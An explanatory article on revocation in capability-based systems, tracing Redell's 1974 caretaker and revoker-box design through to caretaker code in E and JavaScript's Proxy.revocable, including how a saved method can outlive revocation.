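# Revocable forwarders and the caretaker pattern in capability systems

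## What a capability is, and why a granted one cannot be taken back

A revocable forwarder is a software object that passes messages on to another object until someone switches it off. It is used in capability systems, which are operating systems, programming languages and network protocols where a program can use something only if it holds a reference to it. Holders can freely copy these references and give them away, so access is easy to share but hard to take back. The forwarder is the usual remedy. David Redell described it in a 1974 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, and programmers today mostly know it, together with its switch, as the caretaker pattern.

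### A reference that carries permission

A capability is an unforgeable reference that designates an object and carries permission to use it. The object may be a file, a stretch of memory, a printer, another running program, or any other resource a system controls. Redell's *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems* (1974) sketches a composite of the capability machines of its day, in which each capability holds a unique identifier for the object, the object's type, and a set of privileges to access it. A program that holds a capability can copy it at any time, any number of times, and can remove privileges from it but not add them.

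Programming languages have a similar form of capability. In an object-oriented program, an object bundles private data with the procedures, or methods, that work on it, and one object uses another by sending it a message to invoke one of those methods. As *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) explains, Mark Miller's object-capability model treats an ordinary reference from one object to another as the capability. The holder can do whatever the object's methods allow, so no separate list of privileges is needed. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro describe how a programmer can grant read-only access to a file by making a second object that responds only to queries about the file and handing over a reference to that object.

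The same work illustrates the difference this makes with two Unix commands that both copy one file into another. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` must open the files itself. It therefore needs the right to open any file the user might have named, which in practice means all of the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) opens the two files first and passes them to `cat` already open. Unix still runs `cat` with all of the user's rights, but `cat` needs only the two open files. Each open file behaves almost like a capability, because it both identifies a file and lets the program use it.

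Mainstream operating systems mostly use access control lists. For each resource, the system keeps a list of who may use it and checks every request against that list. Removing someone's entry withdraws their access, but a capability system has no such list to edit.

A capability must be a reference that programs cannot forge. A file name doesn't qualify, because anyone can type any name. Neither does a pointer in C++, because a programmer can turn an arbitrary number into a pointer and reach whatever is at that address. *safeL4* (2026) notes that the safe part of Rust can support object capabilities, while code marked as unsafe can manipulate raw pointers and so bypass the protection. Operating systems prevent forgery differently. In seL4, a small operating-system kernel, an application refers to each of its capabilities by an index into its own collection, so knowing another application's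 index numbers doesn't help it.

Capabilities now exist at nearly every level of computing. In *Comparing capability systems*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list what types there were, and Miller replied with a list that included operating systems, processor hardware, programming languages, cryptographic network protocols and signed certificates. Karp needed the answer for a working group that had decided to use capabilities to delegate permissions to, by and between AI agents.

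### Passing a capability on

Writers on capabilities usually give their programs human names. Alice, the grantor, gives access to Bob, the holder. Carol is the target, the object Bob wants to reach, and Ted is anyone to whom Bob passes the access. All four are objects or running programs, though a person or a company may be behind any of them. When Redell writes of one program trusting another, he means the trust of the people behind it.

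Suppose Alice holds references to Bob and Carol. She sends Bob a message with Carol as its argument, written `bob.foo(carol)`, where `foo` stands for whatever Alice is asking Bob to do. When the message arrives, Bob has a reference to Carol, and Alice still has hers. Bob can use his at once or store it for later.

Alice needs only that one message to delegate access. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) gives an example in which Bob is a printer and the message is a request to print information from Carol. The request itself gives the printer the access it needs, so Alice does not have to authorise it first.

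Alice could send Bob a reference to Carol only because she already held references to both. Miller and Shapiro state the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". An object can also get a reference by creating a new object, or its own creator can give it some at the start. But if no references run between two groups of objects, and nothing outside holds references into both, message passing can never connect them.

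The popular comparison of capabilities with keys fails here. People can give a copied key to anyone they meet, but a program in an object-capability system can pass a reference only to a program it can already reach. Someone who wants to keep Bob from getting Alice's reference to Carol can therefore do so by never giving Alice a way to reach Bob. Miller and colleagues attribute much of the confusion about capabilities to the comparison with keys.

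The rule helps less once Bob has the reference to Carol. If he also holds a reference to Ted, he can pass it to Ted without Alice's approval. Redell intended this. He treated free distribution as a basic property of capabilities, and in his typical system anyone who holds a privilege can pass it on without going back to the original donor. He makes an exception for a program that someone has deliberately confined by cutting off its channels to others.

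### Permission and authority

Even if Bob were forbidden to copy the reference, he could use it on Ted's behalf, and Ted would get much of what he wanted. Miller and Shapiro describe such cases by distinguishing permission from authority, two words that security writers often use interchangeably.

Their example is `/etc/passwd`, the file in which Unix systems record user accounts. Alice can read the file and Bob cannot, but Alice can talk to Bob, and she sends him copies of the text. Bob still has no *permission* to read the file, where permission means what a program may do directly with the references it holds. He does have the *authority* to read it, because authority covers every effect a program can cause, directly or through other programs that act for it. Alice is his proxy, and neither of them has broken any rule of the system.

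Bob's authority here depends partly on permissions (Alice may read the file and send messages to Bob) and partly on Alice's behaviour. If she stops sending him the text, he can no longer follow changes to the file, even though no permission has changed.

An intermediary can also pass on much less authority than it has. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives the example of the Unix command for changing a password. An ordinary user has no permission to modify the password file, but the command does, and it will make one kind of change on the user's behalf. The user therefore has the authority to change a password. The command's permission would also let it delete the file, but its programmers wrote no function for that, so the user gets no authority to delete anything.

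Permissions are comparatively easy to reason about. At any instant they form a graph, with objects as points and references as arrows, and Bob has permission to use Carol if an arrow runs from Bob to Carol. Whether Bob will ever have that permission is harder to determine, because it depends on what every object that could introduce them does. An analyst who knows nothing about how those objects behave has to assume the worst and can answer only "no" or "maybe". Authority needs the same caution, though knowing how the objects in between behave can narrow the "maybe" considerably. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined Miller's informal terms in a small object-oriented calculus. It gives separate bounds for what holds now and what may hold eventually, and for what follows from the graph alone and what follows from behaviour.

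### The revocation problem

Redell came to revocation because he expected "computer utilities", in which members of the public would share one large installation, much as they share an electricity supply, and sell or rent programs and data to one another. People who trade this way do not fully trust each other, and the degree of trust changes, as when an employee leaves the company or a tenant falls behind with the rent, perhaps after subletting to somebody the owner has never met. The privileges of the programs involved should then change too, with as little trouble as possible.

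He describes the problem using two programs, A and B, and an object, X, which this report calls Alice, Bob and Carol. Alice gives Bob a capability for Carol. This is enough as long as her trust in him doesn't change. If she comes to trust him less and wants to reduce his privileges, in the basic system she can only send him a second, weaker capability and ask him to use it instead of the first.

If Alice gives Bob a second capability to replace the first, he may keep both. If the first carries privileges P and the second carries Q, he can then exercise P ∪ Q, which contains all of P whatever Alice puts into Q. A further grant can therefore add to what Bob may do but never reduce it. For example, if the first capability lets him read and write a file and the second lets him only read it, he can still write to it. The second effectively replaces the first only when Q includes everything in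 P, which means Alice must trust Bob at least as much as before.

The problem remains even if Bob is honest. He may have stored copies of the first capability, and would have to find and replace every one. He may also have passed some to Ted, who may have passed them on. Alice did not take part in those transfers and has no list of where the copies went, so even with Bob's full cooperation she could not tell when the last one was gone.

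Alice also cannot delete the capability Bob holds. Miller and colleagues write that only the holder can remove a capability from the holder's possession; even the creator of the object it refers to cannot. The same barrier protects Alice's and Bob's private state from each other, and in a system built for programs that distrust each other, a general power to strip others of their references would be a serious security hole. So `bob.foo(carol)` gives Bob access that Miller and Shapiro call "unconditional, full, and perpetual", even if Alice wanted help with only one job.

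Designers of the early machines mostly accepted this. *Issues in Capability-Based Architectures*, which reviews hardware and operating systems from the Burroughs B5000 to the Intel 432, describes free copying as both a strength and a weakness of capability systems. It finds that only one of the systems it examines, IBM's System/38, attempted revocation. For some capabilities, the System/38 kept the access rights in a separate profile, which the object's owner could later change. Using such a capability required an extra lookup, and the capability no longer meant the same thing in every process, so programs could not always share it. The book guesses that the other designers did not want the overhead or, more likely in its view, did not worry enough about how easily capabilities spread.

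Capability systems can revoke access, although some later writers concluded that they cannot. Instead of giving Bob a reference to Carol, Alice can create a forwarder, an object that passes the messages it receives on to Carol, and give Bob a reference to that. She keeps a revoke switch, a separate object or function that makes the forwarder stop. Bob sends his requests to the forwarder and gets Carol's answers back, and if he shares his access with Ted, Ted gets a reference to the same forwarder. To revoke access, Alice uses the switch. She does not need to find Bob's and Ted's references, because they still point to the forwarder, which no longer passes anything on to Carol.

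## Redell's 1974 design: from caretakers to revokers

Redell took a typical capability machine of the early 1970s, tried the methods of revocation that other designers had proposed, and identified where each one failed. One method used a program he called a caretaker. Another used indirection through a small block of memory, and it came close enough to what he wanted that he designed a new operating-system mechanism around it.

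### Searching, forbidding copies, and ownership

Suppose Alice has given Bob a capability for Carol and now trusts him less. The crudest remedy is to find the copies. Most protection systems of the time let one program control another, and that control could include changing the other's memory. If Alice controls Bob, she can search everything he holds and weaken each capability for Carol.

Bob would have to trust Alice totally, since her control extends to everything else he holds, so the method is no use between programs that distrust each other. Her search may also miss copies. If Bob keeps running, the capabilities become what Redell calls "moving targets", and Alice has to stop Bob and every other program that can write to his memory. Even then, some copies may already have gone to Ted. To prevent that, she would have had to confine Bob from the start by limiting all his communication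 with others, which is restrictive for Bob and hard work for Alice. (Confining capabilities is at least easier than confining information. If Bob leaks the bits of a capability through some hidden channel, Ted gets only a number.)

Control did work, within limits, on one machine, the CAP computer at Cambridge. *A Microprogrammed Operating System Kernel* (Herbert, 1978) describes how a supervising process could revoke a capability from the processes beneath it by changing one entry in its own address space. Their address spaces were nested inside the supervisor's, so the change reached every copy they had made, and the supervisor did not have to search for the copies. The processes still had to trust the supervisor completely.

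Other designers had proposed giving each capability a flag that permits copying. Once a program turns the flag off, nobody can turn it on again. Alice can put an uncopyable capability in Bob's memory and weaken it later, confident that no copies exist. But programs pass capabilities by copying them, so Bob could not even pass this one to a subroutine. Redell judged such capabilities "virtually useless". Giving Bob a second, copyable capability that points to the uncopyable one would rescue the scheme, but Redell observes that in a system with such pointers, Alice no longer needs to control Bob.

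Ownership avoids the problem of trust. The owner of an object keeps ultimate control over it and can revoke everyone else's capabilities for it. If Alice owns Carol, she can easily cut everybody off. The system gives Carol a new internal identifier, which disables every existing capability for Carol, and then gives Alice a new capability. To remove only some privileges from everybody, the system would have to suspend all other activity and search every program's memory.

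Revoking from some holders and not others is harder still, because Alice has to specify which ones. Suppose she has given capabilities to Bob and Dan, Bob has passed a copy to Ted, and Dan has passed one to Fay. Alice wants to revoke what she gave Bob, which should also stop Ted but leave Dan and Fay alone. If she revokes only from Bob, Ted keeps his access. If she revokes from everyone except Dan, Fay loses hers. Alice can list the right holders only if she knows about Ted and Fay, and she probably doesn't if holders can copy capabilities freely.

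In another of Redell's cases, Ted has received one capability from Bob and another from Dan. Revoking Bob's access should disable the first capability but not the second, and no list of programs can express this. Ownership does not help Bob either, though he may want to revoke his grant to Ted just as Alice may want to revoke hers to Bob. Alice could make Bob an owner too, but he could then interfere with Dan and Fay.

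### The caretaker as an escape hatch

Redell uses the word "caretaker" more broadly than later writers do. His caretaker is any program that a grantor places between an object and its users, and it can apply any rule its programmer chooses. He introduces it as a standard "escape hatch" in most protection systems, used when the system's own rules don't provide what people need. For example, if Alice wants to give Bob access to an object called Carol, she creates a caretaker, gives it a capability for Carol, and gives Bob only a capability to call the caretaker.

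Redell sees two immediate drawbacks to caretakers. They add the overhead of an extra call to every access, and Bob's code must differ according to whether Alice has interposed a caretaker, unless the system lets programs "masquerade" as other kinds of object. For example, if Carol is a block of memory, Bob would normally write to her with a store instruction. With a caretaker in between, he holds a capability for a program and has to call it instead.

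His more general objection is that the caretaker is only a framework for building a solution. It lets Alice enforce a decision about access, but she still needs a basis for making that decision. In the simplest arrangement, she gives the caretaker a capability with the privileges she wants Bob to have, and the caretaker uses it whenever Bob asks. If she comes to trust Bob less, she gives the caretaker a weaker capability. Bob might have kept using the old one if he had held it himself, but the caretaker is Alice's own program and will switch to the weaker one.

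Difficulties return when Bob and Dan share a caretaker and Alice wants to treat them differently. The caretaker must then identify its callers reliably and record what each may do, which duplicates the operating system's protection machinery. Redell instead gives each holder a separate caretaker with its own privileges. Such a caretaker makes no decisions and only exercises its capability on request, and Redell hoped that a system could get the same effect without running a program each time.

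According to Herbert, the designers of the CAP computer thought revocation undesirable as a matter of policy and would not add machinery for it. A supervisor had control over its own processes, but otherwise users who wanted revocation had to wrap the capability in a guarding program. Herbert found the same faults in this approach as Redell did. The guard always looked like a program, whatever it guarded, and the loss of speed for blocks of memory was "immense".

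### Link segments

To avoid giving Bob a copy of her capability for Carol, Alice can keep it and give him a pointer to it. A plain memory address won't work, because Bob would also need permission to use addresses in Alice's memory, and he could then try others. She could instead give him a capability for only the slot that holds hers, but he would still have it after she emptied the slot, so she could never safely reuse the slot. Redell therefore puts each slot in its own tiny block of memory, called a link segment. Segments are the blocks of memory in these systems, and can hold data, capabilities or both.

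A revocable grant then takes five steps:

1. Alice creates a link segment.
2. She converts a capability for that segment into an *indirect* capability, a special type that the system treats as a pointer to be followed.
3. She copies her own capability for Carol into the link.
4. She reduces the privileges of the copy in the link to what she wants Bob to have.
5. She gives Bob a copy of the indirect capability from step 2.

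To reduce Bob's access later, she repeats step 4 with fewer privileges. To end it, she destroys the link. Bob may have made any number of copies by then, but they all lead to the same link.

Bob can do the same for Ted. He creates a second link, stores his indirect capability in it, and gives Ted an indirect capability for the new link. When Ted uses it, the system goes from Ted's capability to Bob's link, from there to Alice's link, and from there to Carol. Ted gets only those privileges that appear at every stage:

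P(Ted) = P(Ted's capability) ∩ P(Bob's link) ∩ P(Alice's link)

Suppose Ted's capability carries all privileges, the one in Bob's link carries read, and the one in Alice's link carries read and write. Ted can read. If Alice removes read from her link, Bob can only write and Ted can do nothing, even though each link still carries a privilege. Anyone who passes access on can add such a link, and anyone who controls a link can reduce the access of everyone beyond it.

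Redell shows why the indirect type is necessary by considering a system without it, in which Alice gives Bob an ordinary capability for the link segment that lets him use its contents as part of a longer address. This causes four problems. Bob must know how many links lie between him and Carol, because his address needs an extra component for each. A link is also indistinguishable from a target segment that happens to start with a capability. Worse, if Bob's address stops one component short, by accident or on purpose, he gets a copy of the capability stored in the link, which gives him direct access to Carol that Alice can no longer revoke. Finally, only the last link in a chain holds a capability for Carol. Each earlier link holds a capability for the next link, so a distributor who controls an earlier link can break the chain but cannot, for example, remove write access and leave read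 access.

With the indirect type, the operating system follows the chain itself. When a program uses an indirect capability to reach an object, the system replaces it with the capability in the link and removes any privileges the indirect one lacked. It repeats this until it reaches a capability of another type, which designates the target. Bob therefore doesn't need to know how many links there are, and nobody can confuse a link with a target. The system uses the final capability on Bob's behalf without giving it to him, so he cannot bypass the chain. Because privileges intersect at each step, every distributor can adjust them selectively. The system follows the chain only when a program uses the capability, so if Bob copies his indirect capability, he gets another indirect capability.

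A link segment thus behaves like the caretaker that makes no decisions, but without a program to call. Redell was still dissatisfied, because links used extra memory and time, and because granting access took several separate operations that a program could get wrong. If Alice stored the indirect capability itself in the link in step 3, instead of her capability for Carol, the link would point to itself and the operating system would follow it forever. Limiting the length of chains would stop the loop, but Redell found this inelegant. He wanted a single operation that could produce only well-formed chains.

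### Seven goals and a rival design

Redell ends his second chapter with the properties he wants from a new system:

1. Revocation takes effect immediately.
2. A grantor can revoke the different privileges in a capability independently.
3. A grantor can revoke some of the capabilities for an object and leave others, without knowing where copies have gone throughout the system.
4. Anyone who distributes a capability can revoke it, not only the owner of the object.
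5. Users of a capability need not care whether it is revocable.
6. Revocability does not cost too much.
7. Revocation works correctly with type extension, the facility by which programmers define new kinds of object on top of those the system provides.

The second goal comes from the all-or-nothing links, the third and fourth from the failures of ownership, and the fifth from the caretaker that Bob could recognise.

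He considers two ways of building indirection into the system. In one, which a project at Stanford Research Institute was exploring, a program can hold a capability for the connection between another capability and its object. Alice asks the system for a *revoker capability* over Bob's capability. She can use it to remove privileges from Bob's capability and all copies he makes of it, but it gives her no access to Carol.

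Redell illustrates this with two commercial arrangements. In subletting, Alice rents Carol to Bob and keeps a revoker, and Bob rents Carol to Ted and keeps a second one. Either Alice or Bob can cut Ted off. In bill-collecting, Alice gives a collection agency her revoker for Bob's access, so the agency can cut Bob off if he doesn't pay. The agency's revoker is itself a capability, so Alice can keep a revoker for it. If she later renegotiates the contract with Bob, she can disable the agency's revoker without interrupting Bob's access.

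### The reduced family tree

In the design Redell adopts, no special capability authorises revocation. Capabilities for an object depend on one another instead, and revoking one also revokes those derived from it. He starts from a person with second thoughts. If Alice weakens her capability and then gives Bob a copy, the copy is weak. If she gives Bob the copy first, weakening hers has no effect on his. Redell wants a revoke operation for which the order makes no difference:

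revoke(C, P), then copy C = copy C, then revoke(C, P)

Here P is the set of privileges that survive. The equality covers only who may do what after revocation, which cannot undo anything Bob has already done to Carol.

Redell then has to decide which capabilities depend on which. If every capability for Carol depended on every other, all would have the same privileges and any holder could cut off all the rest. Redell next tries a family tree. The original capability is the root, every copy is a child of the capability it came from, and revoking a capability also revokes all its descendants. Alice can now treat Bob and Dan differently, and they cannot interfere with each other or with her. But if she moves her capability within her own memory by copying it and discarding the original, she can no longer revoke the ones she gave to Bob and Dan, because her copy is their sibling rather than their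 parent.

Copying had served two purposes, so Redell provides two operations. *Copy* produces a capability at the same node of the tree, with the same privileges and the same power to revoke. *Son* produces one at a new child node. The result is the *reduced family tree*, in which each node holds a set of interchangeable capabilities.

In the case that ownership could not handle, for example, Ted receives access from both Bob and Dan. For each grant, the grantor uses *son* to create a node and keeps a copy of the new capability.

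```
N0  Alice: original capability for Carol      read, write, delete
 |
 +-- N1  Bob   (Alice keeps a copy)           read, write
 |    |
 |    +-- N2  Ted   (Bob keeps a copy)        read, write
 |
 +-- N3  Dan   (Alice keeps a copy)           read, write
      |
      +-- N4  Ted   (Dan keeps a copy)        read
```

Alice first revokes write at N1. Bob then revokes everything at N2.

| | Bob (N1) | Ted, from Bob (N2) | Dan (N3) | Ted, from Dan (N4) |
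|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | read, write | read, write | read, write | read |
| Alice revokes write at N1 | read | read | read, write | read |
| Bob revokes everything at N2 | read | none | read, write | read |

Alice's revocation affects Ted even if she has never heard of him. Bob can revoke what he gave Ted without owning Carol. Ted can still read because he also has a grant from Dan, which Bob cannot revoke.

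### Revoker boxes and locker boxes

Redell implements the tree by sealing capabilities in boxes, of which he defines three kinds. A box can be opaque in some places, where its own markings replace those of the capability inside, and transparent in others, where the capability's markings show through.

A *revoker box* starts out transparent except for a new identifying number. The *son* operation seals a capability in a revoker box, creating a child node. To revoke a privilege, the system writes an opaque zero over it on the box, so the privilege no longer shows through. The revoke operation works only on a capability whose outermost box is a revoker, and otherwise signals an error.

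A *locker box* always stays transparent. The capability inside works as before, but its holder cannot revoke it. Alice needs lockers if she gives several programs copies of one revocable capability, because otherwise any of them could revoke it for the others. Redell's example is a professor who gives a whole class access to a grading program. The professor wants to be able to end everyone's access together, without managing each student separately, but must stop the students from cutting each other off. One revoker box with a locker around each student's copy does this. Paying renters of a program would each get a separate revoker box, because the owner may want to cut them off one at a time. Alice can give a program she trusts completely a plain copy of her own capability.

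The third kind, the *extender box*, is opaque and is used for type extension. For example, a programmer who defines directories might represent each one as a segment and seal the segment's capability in an extender box marked "directory". Users can then pass the directory around without being able to tamper with the segment. Revocation must also reach inside these boxes, because otherwise Bob could hide a capability from Alice by sealing it in an object of a type he defined himself.

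Redell's implementation revokes capabilities without searching for copies, although he first describes revocation as if the system searched the whole machine and changed each copy. A capability in a program's memory contains little more than an identifying number, and the privileges for that number are in a single entry of a central table. All copies at a node share the number, so changing that entry revokes them all. When a program uses a capability, the system starts from that entry and works inward through any further revoker boxes to the object, intersecting the privileges as it did along a chain of links. Sealing is one operation, and a new box can only go around a capability that already exists, so a program can't create the loops that were a problem with link segments.

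Redell gave up the ability to revoke someone's power to revoke when he chose dependent capabilities. In the bill-collecting example, Alice would have to give the agency a copy of the same revocable capability that Bob holds. The agency could then cut Bob off, but Alice could not dismiss the agency without cutting Bob off too, because revocation affects all copies at a node alike. The agency itself could also use Carol. Unlike a revoker capability, a dependent capability gives access to the object, which Herbert considers the main difference between the two designs.

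Redell accepted the loss because the design was simpler and more efficient and let him handle revocation and type extension with one mechanism. He admitted that the choice was not clear-cut and that someone who needed revocable revocation might reasonably choose differently. Herbert thought less was lost, writing that dependent capabilities don't prevent revocation from being revocable. Herbert's own kernel has a separate access bit for the right to revoke, which may be what he had in mind.

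### Access that lapses when a call returns

Redell's fourth chapter puts the boxes to use. When Alice calls Bob to do one job, as when she asks a printer to print a file, he needs access to Carol only until he has finished. Redell changes the call operation so that Alice can mark each capability she passes as revocable or not:

call(Bob, P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, R)

R is a list of yes-or-no values, one for each parameter. For every parameter marked "yes", the system seals the capability in a new revoker box, gives one copy to Bob, and puts another on the stack that already holds Bob's return point. When Bob returns, the system takes these copies off the stack and revokes all their privileges. Any copy Bob has kept or given to Ted then stops working. Alice doesn't have to remember to revoke anything, and no locker is needed because Bob is the only program to receive the sealed capability from her.

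A caller can leave parameters unmarked when she calls a program she trusts. Redell expected this to be usual, because most calls in practice went to the operating system's own services, and revoking their parameters would be wasted effort. It would also break some services, because a program can't store capabilities for later use if they expire when it returns.

Redell's directories are a service of this kind. A directory stores capabilities under names, and each entry has an access list that pairs locks with privileges. A program that presents a matching key receives a capability with those privileges. The keys are themselves capabilities, so users can form a group by passing a key around. When the owner of an entry adds a lock, the directory service seals the stored capability in a revoker box and sets its privileges. When a program presents the key, the service gives it a copy in a locker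 box. If the owner later reduces the privileges for that lock, the change also applies to every capability that programs have already obtained with the key. Users can edit an access list, as on a conventional system, and still pass their capabilities on.

He mentions other services without developing them. One is a rental agent, which would guarantee the owner that access ends when the contract does, and the renter that it won't end sooner.

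Revocation in the basic design is permanent. Redell points out, however, that a system which can write zeros on a revoker box can also erase them, and he suggests an optional "unrevoke" operation. Alice could then suspend Bob's access and later restore it without distributing new capabilities. Lockers would gain a second purpose, which is to stop Bob from restoring the privileges Alice had just removed. But the system could no longer automatically delete a table entry that had no privileges left, as it normally does, because Alice might want them back. Unrevoking also fits awkwardly into the family tree. Redell left it out of the main design. Herbert included both temporary and permanent revocation in his kernel for the CAP, and judged that Redell's scheme needed only a few changes to allow temporary revocation.

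### Who invented the caretaker

Programmers today usually credit Redell with the caretaker pattern. Miller and Shapiro discuss revocation under the heading "Redell's 1974 Caretaker Pattern" and call their own code, a forwarder with a separate switch, a slight simplification of that pattern.

The thesis supports only part of this credit. Redell presents the programmed caretaker as something most protection systems already allowed, and writes more about its defects than its merits. He puts the name in quotation marks and cites nobody for it, so it is unclear from the thesis whether he coined it. The later pattern is closest to his arrangement with a separate caretaker for each holder, where the caretaker makes no decisions and Alice changes what it can reach. He treats that arrangement as a step towards link segments, not as a design to recommend.

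Redell's own contribution is the indirection built into the operating system: the reduced family tree, the boxes that implement it, and the services that use them. He calls the system "unimplemented" and says he is therefore obliged to argue for its practicality in detail. Miller and Shapiro's code is more than a "slight" simplification of his final design, which lets Alice revoke one privilege and leave another and lets Bob use a revocable capability exactly as he would any other.

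Redell's vocabulary can mislead modern readers too. Miller and Shapiro call their switch a revoker, but in Redell's final design the revoker is the box around the capability that Bob holds, and is closer to their forwarder. Their switch resembles the revoker capability, the alternative that Redell rejected.

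## The caretaker in E and JavaScript

Miller and Shapiro wrote their caretaker in E, an object-capability language in which objects interact only by sending messages. JavaScript now has a built-in function for the pattern. But a JavaScript program can take a method out of an object and keep it, so Bob may still have access after Alice uses the function and thinks she has revoked it.

### A caretaker in E

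Without its type declarations, Miller and Shapiro's code is:

```
def caretakerMaker {
    to make(var target) {
        def caretaker {
            match [verb, args] { E.call(target, verb, args) }
        }
        def revoker {
            to revoke() { target := null }
        }
        ^[caretaker, revoker]
    }
}
```

Here `def` defines an object, `to` defines a method, and `^` returns a value. Alice passes Carol to `make` and gets back two objects, the forwarder and its switch. She gives Bob only the first:

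```
def [carol2, carol2Rvkr] := caretakerMaker.make(carol)
bob.foo(carol2)
```

Suppose Carol is a counter with a method `inc(n)`, which adds `n` and returns the new total. When Bob calls `carol2.inc(3)`, four things happen:

1. The caretaker has no method named `inc`, so E gives the message to the `match` clause, which accepts whatever the object's methods don't.
2. The clause sets `verb` to `"inc"` and `args` to the list `[3]`.
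3. `E.call(target, verb, args)` looks up the current value of `target`, finds Carol, and sends her `inc(3)`.
4. Carol returns the new total, which becomes the result of Bob's call.

The caretaker's code doesn't mention `inc`, so it works for any target.

Variables in E are fixed unless the programmer declares them with `var`, as `target` is here. The caretaker and the revoker share this variable. When Alice calls `carol2Rvkr.revoke()`, the revoker sets it to `null`. The next time Bob sends `inc(3)`, `target` is `null` at step 3 and has no such method, so the call fails. Calls through Ted's copy of `carol2` fail too. Each call to `make` creates a new `target`, so Alice can make caretakers for Bob and Dan and revoke them separately.

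### Why the switch is a separate object

If Alice had instead given the caretaker its own `revoke` method, Bob could have called it too, because anyone who can send a message to an object in E can call any of its methods. If he shared the forwarder with Ted, either of them could cut the other off, which is the problem Redell's locker boxes solved.

The caretaker's `revoke` method could also intercept messages meant for Carol. If she manages subscriptions and has a `revoke` method of her own, a `revoke` message sent to her through the caretaker would switch off the caretaker instead, because the `match` clause receives only messages that no method accepts.

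With two objects, Alice can also let someone end Bob's access without letting them use Carol. In Redell's bill-collecting example, she would give the agency `carol2Rvkr`, whose only method is `revoke`. That object is an ordinary target too, so she can put a second caretaker in front of it:

```
def [agencySwitch, dismissAgency] := caretakerMaker.make(carol2Rvkr)
```

The agency gets `agencySwitch` and can use it to cut Bob off. If Alice calls `dismissAgency.revoke()` first, the agency loses that power and Bob keeps his access. Redell gave up this ability in his final design, but in E it takes only one more line of code.

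### Closures and proxies in JavaScript

In JavaScript, a function can keep using the variables around it after the code that created them has finished. Such a function is called a closure, and programmers use closures to give objects private state. Here are a counter and a caretaker for it:

```js
function makeCounter() {
  let count = 0;
  return {
    inc(n) { count += n; return count; },
    read() { return count; },
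  };
}

function makeCounterCaretaker(target) {
  return {
    forwarder: {
      inc: (n) => target.inc(n),
      read: () => target.read(),
    },
    revoke() { target = null; },
  };
}
```

As in E, the forwarder and the switch share `target`. After `revoke()`, calling `forwarder.inc(3)` looks for a method on `null`, and JavaScript throws a `TypeError`. But this caretaker only fits counters. Van Cutsem and Miller (2012), in *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API*, point out that programmers without proxies have to write a different caretaker for each kind of object. (ECMAScript is the official name of the JavaScript standard.)

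A proxy is an object that stands in for a target. When a program reads or sets one of its properties, or performs some other basic operation on it, JavaScript looks in a third object, the handler, for a function to deal with that operation. These functions are called traps. If the handler has no trap for an operation, JavaScript performs it on the target. A proxy with an empty handler therefore forwards everything, and `Proxy.revocable` creates one together with a switch:

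```js
const carol = makeCounter();
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(carol, {});

proxy.inc(3);   // 3
revoke();
proxy.inc(3);   // TypeError
```

MDN's *Proxy.revocable()*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, and the text of the standard, Ecma International's *10.5 Proxy Object Internal Methods and Internal Slots*, together give the effects of `revoke()`:

- Any later operation that would have gone to the handler throws a `TypeError`. The standard defines thirteen such operations, and each begins by checking whether the proxy still has a target.
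- The proxy loses its references to the target and the handler. If nothing else refers to them, JavaScript can reclaim their memory, even while Bob still holds the proxy.
- Calling `revoke()` again does nothing. The first call also removes the function's own reference to the proxy.
- `typeof proxy` still gives `"object"`, or `"function"` if the target was a function, because `typeof` doesn't consult the handler. The standard fixes whether a proxy is callable when a program creates it.
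- Nobody can restore the proxy.

Bob can still compare the dead proxy with other objects, store it, or pass it to Ted, because none of these operations invokes the handler.

### A switch that toggles

Alice may want to suspend Bob's access for a while. Van Cutsem and Miller's own JavaScript caretaker has a variable, `enabled`, that its `revoke` function sets to false. A second function that sets it back to true makes the switch reversible:

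```js
function makePausable(target) {
  let enabled = true;
  const handler = new Proxy({}, {
    get(_, trapName) {
      if (!enabled) throw new Error("suspended");
      return Reflect[trapName];
    },
  });
  return {
    proxy: new Proxy(target, handler),
    suspend() { enabled = false; },
    resume() { enabled = true; },
  };
}
```

The handler here is itself a proxy, a technique from the same paper. JavaScript reads the matching trap from the handler before it carries out anything Bob does to the outer proxy, so a single `get` trap on the handler can check `enabled` before every operation. `Reflect` is a built-in object whose functions carry out each operation in the normal way.

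This is the "unrevoke" operation that Redell left out of his main design. When Alice calls `resume()`, Bob's references start working again, and so do Ted's, even if Alice doesn't want Ted to regain access. With `Proxy.revocable`, she would have to make a new forwarder and send it to Bob, who might have stored the old one in many places, but she could also ask him not to share it this time.

The toggle has to keep its reference to Carol, so suspending access frees no memory. Alice must also trust its holder more. Someone with the `revoke` function from `Proxy.revocable` can at worst end Bob's access too early, while someone with `resume` can restore access that Alice meant to end. She can give out `suspend` alone, or combine the two designs by passing the handler above to `Proxy.revocable`. She could then suspend and resume access as often as she liked, and later end it permanently.

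### The saved method

An empty handler leaves a hole. Suppose Bob copies a method into a variable before Alice revokes his access:

```js
const carol = makeCounter();
const { proxy, revoke } = Proxy.revocable(carol, {});

const saved = proxy.inc;   // Bob keeps the method
revoke();
proxy.inc(1);              // TypeError
saved(1);                  // 1
saved(1);                  // 2
```

Bob can keep increasing Carol's count for as long as he likes. JavaScript carries out `proxy.inc(1)` in two steps rather than as a single message. It reads the property `inc`, which gives a function, and then calls that function. Under the standard, if a proxy's handler has no `get` trap, reading a property from the proxy returns whatever the target returns. `saved` is therefore Carol's own `inc` function. Revoking the proxy makes the first step fail, but Bob has already done that step and needs only the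 second.

The function still works because `count` is a variable in its closure. If the method kept the total in an ordinary property, it would read `this.count`, where `this` is the object the method is called on. Bob could supply only the proxy as that object, and reading `count` from a revoked proxy throws an error. Unfortunately, programmers who care about security tend to use closures. *Hardened JavaScript*, Agoric's guide to the secure form of the language that the company uses for smart contracts, opens with a counter that keeps `count` in a closure.

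Van Cutsem and Miller's published caretaker has the same hole. Its `get` trap checks `enabled` and then returns the target's property unchanged. They acknowledge the general limitation that objects passed through the caretaker don't become revocable, and give the example of a method that returns `this`. Functions are objects in JavaScript, so the limitation applies to methods too.

E doesn't have this problem, because Bob can't get the `inc` method from `carol2`. He can only send it the name `inc` and the arguments together, and `E.call` looks up `target` each time. The hand-written JavaScript caretaker is also safe. Bob can save `forwarder.inc`, but that function belongs to the forwarder and looks up `target` whenever he calls it.

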